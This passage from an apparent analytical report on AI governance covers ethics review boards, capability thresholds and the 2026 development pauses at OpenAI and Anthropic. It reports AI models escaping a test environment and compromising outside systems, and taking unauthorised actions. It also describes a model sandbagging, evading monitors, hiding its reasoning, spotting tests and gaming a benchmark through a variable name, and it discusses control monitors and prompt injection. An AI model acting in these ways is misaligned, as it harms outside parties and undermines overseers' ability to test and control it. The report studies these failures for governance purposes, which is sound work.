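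Staff may also show little interest in review procedures. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an active governance team that coached colleagues and gave them training materials, with little effect. A data scientist immediately told the researchers that a project raised no responsible AI concerns, and a developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Her answer supports making review compulsory. But *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares four organisations with ethics commitments and governance structures, links competitive pressure to more urgent deployment and less opportunity to raise concerns with senior people. Four cases can't establish a general rule, but they are consistent with what Ali's interviewees said about launch dates.

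### Algorithm review boards

Some banks and health-care organisations have made review compulsory. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of them had an algorithm review board, an internal committee that examines algorithms before or during their use. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one in a technology company. Both finance boards and three of the health-care boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The other three boards could not.

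The finance boards reviewed every model and examined the riskier ones more closely. A low-risk model might get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. One interviewee in health care said the process for tools that work with electronic health records took more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A frontier AI company would find that timetable very hard to accept.

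Hadley and colleagues also asked what such governance needs to succeed. Ten interviewees named a connection to the organisation's existing committees and methods, six named support from leaders, and six named an existing culture of regulation. Thirteen named the tension with profit as an obstacle. All of this is opinion, because almost nobody could say how they would recognise success. Some boards counted their reviews or approvals, and one used the absence of public failures as its measure, although that could also be due to luck. The opinions are still plausible. Banks, for example, were already used to checking their financial models, so a reviewer of algorithms had a recognised place in the process.

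It is also hard to find out how often reviewers stop a project before launch. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected 91 publicly documented cases in which an organisation gave up an AI system. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them, but in 85% of the cases the organisation had already deployed the system. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had dropped and five that they thought should have been dropped. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17 cases, while development problems such as poor data or weak performance played a part in 14.

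The public cases come from a database of incidents and controversies, and the survey was tiny, so neither group is typical. Even so, the contrast suggests that ethical objections often take effect only after outsiders have seen the harm. Earlier review might change that, because a company loses very little by rejecting an idea before investing in it. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) reports discussions in which practitioners assessed several ideas for AI products together at that stage and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds.

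### Stanford's review of research proposals

The best evidence that review can change a project comes from Stanford University, where reviewers stepped in early. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI would not release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

Applicants first wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design followed them. This became a requirement after early applicants named a danger and then argued it was unlikely. Once the institute had chosen the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel read each one and scored their concern from one to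 five. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals, and either cleared a project or asked the researchers to respond. It could recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16, including all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41. For a large project on AI tutors, the panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged might neglect the students most likely to drop out, and the researchers agreed to work with experts on educational equity. The panel accepted a softer promise from researchers on a project to sense stress at work, who said they would explain the privacy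 features of their design in every paper.

In a survey answered by 23 of the 35 lead researchers on small grants, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, including one whose team had reconsidered its main research question to put privacy first. Six were still at an early stage and expected an effect later. Five saw no change, and one said the panel's concerns had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

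Four out of 16 is probably a better guide to the review's effect than 58%, because it is easier to say that a review influenced you than to say how. There was no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Still, a review that changes even a quarter of projects is useful, and this one took applicants little time. The university kept it going. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years' experience of running the review as a condition of the institute's grants.

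Reviewers have less success once they lose their leverage. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers at a leading AI conference had flagged on ethical grounds and that were resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. For 217 papers, their authors did nothing visible about the concern, and for 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to their methods or procedures, such as removing personal identifiers or adding a safety evaluation.

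Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had failed. The 17% may be too low, because the study could not count authors who abandoned a project after a flag. It may also be too high, since some authors would have changed their methods anyway. Stanford's panel had an advantage over these reviewers because it saw projects before the work was done, when the researchers still needed the money.

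A company about to launch a product is closer to the conference author than to the Stanford applicant. It has already paid for the training, customers may be waiting, and changing the design is expensive. Stanford researchers had a financial incentive to complete the review because they got money by doing so, but a company's financial incentive is to launch. A company's reviewers also usually work for the same managers as the people whose product they examine, while Stanford's were professors outside the project team.

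Bernstein and his colleagues suggested that a company could make some other resource, such as permission to hire, conditional on review. At an AI developer, computing time would be an obvious choice, provided someone had the power to withhold it.

### Hospital and university ethics committees

Hospitals and universities have had compulsory review of research on people for about fifty years, but there is little good evidence that it protects them. In the United States, institutional review boards do this work. They followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. When Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of these boards in 2011, they found plenty of evidence that boards made inconsistent decisions, but no study that measured how well they protected participants. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office was still urging federal agencies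 to work out how to measure this.

The boards may do good that is hard to measure, because a researcher who knows that a committee will read the plan may drop its worst parts before submitting it. One engineer at Stanford said the team had tried to imagine bad uses of its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. But without evidence of how much good the boards do, AI companies should be modest about their own committees, which are newer and have usually had less power.

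Hospitals have more rigorously tested a different service, ethics consultation, in which an adviser helps staff, patients and families who disagree about treatment. Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in 2003, with 551 intensive care patients. Consultation made no difference to how many patients died. Among those who died before leaving hospital, patients in the consultation group had spent fewer days there and fewer days on a ventilator, which suggests that the advice shortened treatment that was not going to save them. The advisers had no veto, but they dealt with one patient at a time and advised doctors while they could still use the advice.

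Companies could not simply copy university ethics boards. Under US rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research findings, which would exclude much of what worries people about AI. Projects that only use existing data are often exempt. None of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought such a board was enough to govern AI.

### Google's external council

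On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It planned four meetings that year. Two appointments caused trouble almost at once. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and critics objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Dyan Gibbens was a sensitive choice because she ran a drone company, and less than a year earlier Google employees had protested against their employer's work on drone footage for the Pentagon.

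Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council within days, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Better appointments might have saved the council, but they would not have given it much influence, because Google had promised only to listen. Its eight members, who had other jobs, would have had four meetings to understand the products of a company with roughly 100,000 employees, and would have depended on Google to tell them what was worth discussing. Employees who protested forced a reversal in nine days, although they had no formal role in the decision.

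### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board in 2018. The board met formally twice a year and was in contact with the company between meetings. Members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The Policing Project at New York University provided staff. The board could only advise, but it had a much narrower subject than Google's council, and its members knew a good deal about policing.

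In June 2019 Axon's ethics board published a report advising the company not to put face recognition on its body cameras. The board argued that the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. Companies have rarely given up a whole product on an ethics board's advice. But face recognition was unpopular at the time, and San Francisco had banned its own police from using it a month earlier, so Axon might have waited anyway.

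In the spring of 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a limited police trial of drones that carried Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, with almost no warning to the board, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools, a much bigger project than the one the board had rejected. Within days nine board members had resigned and Smith had paused the project.

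The board's vote did not stop the plan, but its members then helped stop it by resigning. Public resignation may be the most powerful option for advisers who care about their reputations, but they can use it only once. Axon later set up a different advisory council on ethics and equity, without most of the people who had been willing to defy the company.

The decision on face recognition held for about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces to a watch list of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers took part, but they didn't learn of matches while on patrol, and other staff checked the results later. Smith described the trial as early-stage field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old ethics board, worried that Axon was going ahead without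 enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

In 2019 Axon had only agreed to wait, and face recognition had improved since then, so Axon didn't exactly break a promise in Edmonton. But the board's advice had left open when the technology would be good enough, and by 2025 most of the people who gave that advice were no longer on the board to decide.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, and advises on the rules behind those decisions. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, so the company can't cut off the money after an awkward ruling. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Meta has bound itself to follow the board's decisions on individual posts, but it only has to reply to policy recommendations.

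*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is at least 225, far more than any other ethics board described here can claim. The figure should be discounted somewhat, because it combines full and partial adoption and counts a clearer notice to users the same as a new policy. Meta may also have been planning some of the changes already. But even if half would have happened anyway, the board has changed Meta's rules many times.

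Meta has been less willing to follow recommendations that would hurt its interests more. In 2023 the board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta followed the board's order to take the video down but refused its recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

The board has also struggled to find out what Meta is doing. In 2021, after the press exposed cross-check, a system that gave prominent users special treatment, the board concluded that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The changes were among Meta's most important content decisions in years,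 and the board had a say only after Meta had announced them.

### Why the boards fared differently

The histories of the three boards are easier to explain by how the companies set them up than by how sincere their founders were.

| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eight outsiders chosen by Google | Outside experts, many on policing | Outsiders with fixed terms |
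| Access | Four planned meetings | Two formal meetings a year, with contact in between | Information about cases, mostly from Meta |
| Power | Advice | Advice | Binding on posts, advice on policy |
| Publication | Nothing before it closed | Public reports | Reasoned decisions, with public replies from Meta |

Google's council failed because of its membership before anyone could test the rest of its design. A selection committee with time to consult employees might have avoided this. Meta used a more careful process for its board and has kept the board going through some very unpopular decisions.

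Publishing its advice strengthened Axon's board. Its advice on face recognition appeared in a public report, so Axon would have had to reject it openly. The board voted on drones in private, and the public learned of the vote only after Smith had announced his plan. An adviser who can publish before the company acts has some power even without a veto, because a company that rejects the advice then has to explain why.

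Access to information matters as much as formal power. The Oversight Board could make a binding decision about a post without knowing how Meta's cross-check program had treated the person who wrote it. Members of internal committees can talk to colleagues and see how the company works, but managers can dismiss them or close the committee. A few outside members with the right to request documents and speak to staff privately would have some of that access and some independence from management.

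Meta gave up little by agreeing to binding decisions on individual posts, because removing or restoring one costs the company almost nothing. A binding decision on a product launch could cost an AI developer far more, and none of the three companies gave outsiders the power to make one. How easily such a power could be enforced would also depend on its legal form. If a company breaks a contract with its ethics board, a court will often award compensation without forcing the company to comply, whereas rights attached to shares or written into the company's charter are easier to enforce.

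Anthropic used shares to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust power, and the trust's appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep some power to override it. They recommend funding that a company can't take back, longer terms with removal only for good cause, and published reasons for every decision. Their own board has most of these protections, and its experience suggests adding a right to see important policy changes before the company announces them.

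## Capability thresholds: how they are set, crossed and rewritten

Outside advisers can only object to decisions that others are about to make, whereas a company that sets a capability threshold tries to decide in advance, when no launch depends on the answer. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and in September it concluded that the model had. OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions from August through November are the best evidence so far of how much thresholds control what companies do.

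### What a threshold consists of

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible way for the model to cause severe harm, and to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement requirement excludes some serious dangers. In April 2025, the company removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of tracked dangers, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

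Each tracked category has two levels, "High" for abilities that make an existing danger much worse and "Critical" for those that create a new kind of danger. The framework defines these levels for cybersecurity roughly as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (either is enough) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets from a general goal |
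| Response | Strong security during development, and safeguards before release and before large-scale use inside the company | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

Words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave a lot to judgement, and OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". It also can't test the described ability directly, because it can't have a model attack real power stations and banks. Staff instead use proxy tests and argue from the results whether a model meets the definition.

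ExploitBench, one of these proxies, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a program that browsers use to run code from websites. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the source code for each flaw, a short description and the repair that programmers later made, but no working attack. An automatic grader checks which of 16 steps the model completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last step in any of five attempts earns full marks for that flaw. Astra earned full marks on all 41, but memory helped. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one.

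Staff also wrote 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra solved ten, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. OpenAI adds that its security also relies on other barriers around these programs, but the result is still relevant to a company that has to keep such a model inside its test environment.

The expert tests on a browser and an operating system came closest to the definition. Up to 64 copies of Astra worked together, and OpenAI did not let its specialists offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours.

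Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks worked on browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database, but Irregular saw none succeed against a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI applied the Critical label even though it could have found a reason in Irregular's report not to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the rating, though he criticised much else about the release in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. OpenAI seems to have used its discretion cautiously, but customers could also learn from the label how capable the model was, and OpenAI finalised the label only once it believed its safeguards were good enough for a launch.

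### Choosing the tests and the pass marks

OpenAI's discretion over a threshold goes beyond the final judgement, because it also chooses the tests and decides what score should cause concern. For the High level, it can compare the model with people. In one biology test in Astra's system card, on troubleshooting laboratory work, 12 scientists with doctorates answered the same questions as the model. OpenAI set the mark for concern at 36.4%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%.

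Human experts are a less useful benchmark at the Critical level, because its definition concerns helping an expert do something new. OpenAI introduced three new tests based on unpublished experiments. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. OpenAI chose the pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that choosing them was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, below the pass mark of 0.60. It also fell short on the other two, and OpenAI did not rate it Critical for biology. That conclusion may well be right, since Astra had improved little on Sol in this field. But nobody knows yet whether a model that scored 0.60 would be much more useful to someone designing a pathogen than one that scored 0.50.

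The company also retired two older tests for the Critical level. In one, the model had to pick out the protein designs that bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test's software, which is a good reason to drop the test. OpenAI published Astra's scores on both tests before retiring them. The scores were far below the old pass marks, so outsiders can at least see that OpenAI was not hiding a crossed threshold.

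It is harder to see how close the model came to the threshold for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken up hours or days of OpenAI researchers' time, and the company judged this below the High level. Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell from the card how high a result would have to be to require a response.

These scores reflect the model's capabilities only if it was trying. When staff tell Astra to do badly on purpose, it can do so without being caught, and the framework recommends either finding a way around such behaviour or assuming the worst plausible score. To correct for refusals, OpenAI counts them as successes in some biology tests, but this wouldn't catch a model that deliberately gave wrong answers. Mowshowitz thought that testers would probably still notice, because Astra could not yet keep up the pretence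 across so many different tests. This is reasonable for Astra in September 2026, but later models may not have that limitation.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI changed its published rules before applying them to Astra. Under the framework of December 2023, staff scored each model low, medium, high or critical after accounting for its safeguards. The company could release only models that scored medium or lower, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, drops the two lower levels and rates a model's ability before safeguards. It allows OpenAI to release a High or Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

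OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objected that the phrase about sufficiently minimising the risk means almost nothing, because that would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. The framework lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat the list as a definitive checklist. The criticism of the wording is right, but the old rule was not much more precise, since somebody had to judge how far the safeguards lowered the score.

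The revision was stricter about one thing, the safeguards required against the model's own misbehaviour while the company is still using it internally. The old version had a single sentence on the subject. The AI Lab Watch post welcomed this change, which became important in 2026.

Press coverage concentrated on what OpenAI had removed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the fact that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Another change drew criticism because it concerned competitors. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in some area and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge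 the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This clause is sensible in one respect. Once criminals can get a dangerous kind of help from another company's model, they lose little when OpenAI's model refuses them, while honest users still face blocked requests and delays. But the clause also lets the least careful developer set the level against which the others measure themselves. OpenAI wrote the last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, but a company can be more careful than a very careless rival and still not be careful. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions held. It did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, so nobody has yet seen how it would use it.

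### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic went further ten months later, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Time magazine reported that the company would now commit to delaying development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic turned much of what it had promised to do alone into recommendations for the whole industry.

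Anthropic's main reason was competition. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarised its argument that the world ends up less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the lab that stopped would lose its influence over how the technology develops. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were pressing ahead. The company's other reason was that its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model was dangerous, which also made a fixed trigger harder to defend.

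Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft of the policy. He told Time he worried that without the trigger, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Even a crude threshold can be useful because it forces a company to stop and decide at a particular point.

Anthropic's main argument is also weak because every leading company can make it about the others. If they all do, none of them will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did. The argument supports a common rule better than it supports having no rule in the meantime. But it has some basis, since a company that stopped for a year would probably fall behind and lose customers to models it considered less safe. It is less clear that a pause of a few weeks would have the same effect, and both companies had tried one by the end of the year.

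### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its first pause, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in any research job that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Astra was not involved in the attack, but the pause covered some of its training.

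On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold for Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. According to TNW, it was possibly the first time a leading lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

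On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account. The two-week pause was over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and studied how the models behaved. A significant amount of other work on Astra was also on hold until engineers could move it to more secure systems. The company had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. This trigger is much more definite than anything in the published framework, but it applies to a single task rather than to a model's development.

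The effects of the attack and the threshold can be partly separated. OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to the attack. The threshold best explains the additional restrictions on Astra, which the company announced with the finding of 7 August and described as steps under the framework. The reason for holding back the largest run is less clear. That run would have trained future versions of Astra, and the framework requires extra protection for models that the company expects to reach the Critical level. But the framework did not require OpenAI to hold back the run or specify how long a delay should last. The managers used their discretion, and both the recent attack and the threshold gave them reason to delay it.

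Anthropic did not publicly follow OpenAI at this stage. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

### Why OpenAI judged Astra safe to release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical.

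The case for release rested on two claims. The first was that criminals would gain little from the model. Astra refused far more harmful requests than Sol, separate programs checked its answers, and OpenAI kept the strongest functions for approved users. According to OpenAI, under the standard safeguards Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for security specialists in its trusted access programme. Four private firms hired to break the safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's automated searches found some new methods of getting the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

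The other claim was that Astra would not attack anything by itself. For this, OpenAI relied on its tests of the model's behaviour and on monitors that can stop a task. It also concluded from tests done after the Hugging Face attack that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

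OpenAI admits that the monitors work alongside the model, so Astra can do some harm before they step in, and that they may miss misbehaviour altogether. Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to the behaviour tests. Astra never attacked the decoy targets, which Sol had attacked in more than half of its tests, and OpenAI treated this as evidence of better alignment. Mowshowitz thought Astra had probably recognised the trap. In a sample of ordinary tasks, Astra remarked 9.6% of the time in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. It was also better than Sol at keeping its thoughts out of that reasoning. Mowshowitz would have been more reassured if the attacks had fallen by half or three-quarters instead of to zero, because a model that never misbehaves where it would be caught may have learned only to avoid being caught.

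This argument shouldn't be pushed too far, since it comes close to treating a perfect score as a failure, and training may have worked. But the score is consistent with both explanations. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its system card to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Mowshowitz did not think the release was irresponsible. He objected more to OpenAI advertising the model as its most aligned.

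### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

The release followed the framework's procedure, from the Safeguards Report to the leadership's decision. As promised, the company published test results for each tracked category, along with a summary of the safeguards.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed the instruction for the Critical level, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In April 2025 it had not specified any. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August and not resumed until it had specified them, but it stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules.

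The company can fairly reply that on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and that it imposed stricter controls the same day. By the time it found that Astra was Critical, on 1 September, it had also set out what safeguards at this level must do. They must robustly prevent criminals from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain any attack that the model starts. If this counts as specifying a standard, the company was never formally required to halt.

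That reading fits the words, but it makes the halt very easy to avoid. A company that suspects a model is Critical can keep working on it under whatever controls it thinks suitable, write the missing standard in the meantime, and announce the finding and the standard together. OpenAI's announced standard also describes results but sets no level that an outsider could measure. OpenAI seems to have kept to the rule's purpose, which was to have protections in place before going further, and the wording seems too loose to have required much more.

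In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that a rewrite was under way on 18 August, but the September announcements still applied the 2025 definitions and mentioned no new version. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had only said that it expected to make the update. However, it had planned to think about this level calmly and in advance, and it ended up doing much of the work while the model was waiting for release.

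The other passage concerns models that can undermine their own safeguards. The framework suggests that the case for the safety of a model at High or Critical should hold up despite this ability. OpenAI responded to evidence that Astra could evade its monitors by arguing that the model broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall, and that evasion probably worked mainly on tasks needing little reasoning. This is the kind of argument the framework calls for, but it relies mostly on Astra's alignment, which the behaviour tests could not settle.

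How much the August pauses achieved also depends on what happened next. OpenAI disclosed in September that a new internal model had been in training since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run, and was already setting records on its benchmarks. Four days into training, staff set the model to work on a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which it had solved by 5 September. Mowshowitz noted that the effort used about 10,000 copies of the model at once, and doubted that anyone could have established in a few days that the model was aligned. He argued that a two-week pause means little if a week of training is enough to overtake Astra.

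The August pauses were useful because they gave OpenAI time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it trained the new model under those protections. But Mowshowitz has a point about the threshold. OpenAI designed it for slower progress, and was already training its next model by the time it finished the paperwork for one Critical model.

### Anthropic's pauses

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some of its work after its models took unauthorised actions on outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own evaluations, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some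 high-risk exercises still needed staff review or better monitoring.

The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and told them they could return only when their teams met certain security criteria. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. This probably cost Anthropic more than the suspended training did, and it is hard to explain as publicity, because the company did not announce it until later.

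Incidents triggered these pauses. Anthropic did not attribute them to a threshold, and in February it had dropped its promise to stop at one. The pauses are evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise, which partly supports Anthropic's claim that it could drop the promise and remain cautious. They are also in tension with its public suggestion in August that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

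Both companies slowed parts of their work in the same summer, apparently without an agreement, and neither seems to have lost its place among the leaders. This suggests that a company can slow some of its work for a few weeks without falling behind, contrary to the most pessimistic version of the argument that competition prevents companies from slowing down. It doesn't refute the argument as a whole, since the pauses were short and partial, and each company had just been embarrassed by its own models.

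Company discretion played a larger part in the autumn. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests, for which the framework sets no cut-off score. Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing the development of AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported its main disclosure, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment work. Amodei wrote that no security incident or credible threat of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused model launches.

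By Amodei's account, neither a threshold nor an incident caused this delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Of the year's pauses, this one is the hardest to dismiss, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before he announced it, and new shareholders seldom welcome a late product. Some doubt remains because only Anthropic knows when it first planned to begin, and a company may have ordinary reasons to start a training run late, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished design.

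Amodei added one new rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. He called the rule experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Unlike a capability threshold, it doesn't require staff to show that a model is dangerous. They only have to decide that it is more advanced than earlier models, which is much easier. Because the wait is a fixed number of days, an employee or an outside evaluator inside the company could check whether managers had kept to it. Fourteen days is short, but OpenAI had started using its new model on a major mathematical problem after only four days.

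### Proposals for shared thresholds

If competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone, a rule that binds every developer would remove much of the difficulty. By late August the leading companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. They preferred "pacing" to "pausing", and none of them had stopped work altogether. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

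Each of those adjectives stands for an unsolved problem. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which is one reason to want a government involved. Companies would also need a way to check that the others had stopped, and training is easy to hide from outsiders. An agreement that left out one capable developer might only change who was in the lead.

Amodei's November essay proposed legislation to deal with some of this. It would make companies assess the risks of their models, accept testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the most advanced development. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. But he also described a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", so the proposal would slow progress rather than set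 a line that nobody may cross.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September would require a company to produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Because this duty depends on the stage of work rather than on a capability threshold, a company can't avoid it by disputing a test result. But somebody must still decide whether the documentation is good enough, and a company that judges its own may reach the answer it wants.

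A shared capability threshold would need shared tests, but each developer now largely chooses its own. The same model could be rated Critical at one company and High at another even if both tested it honestly. Some common measures are beginning to appear. Mowshowitz cited tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, as a good example of results that can be compared between companies, and he wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to develop more of them together. OpenAI was also working with other firms on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get past a model's refusals. Two companies that both call their safeguards sufficient could use such a scale to check whether they mean the same thing, though it would not establish when to stop.

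## Company bans on military and surveillance uses

Bans on particular uses are even harder to check than capability thresholds, because armies and intelligence agencies show their suppliers as little as they can. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all banned some military or surveillance uses, and all four bans have come under serious pressure.

### How a use ban works

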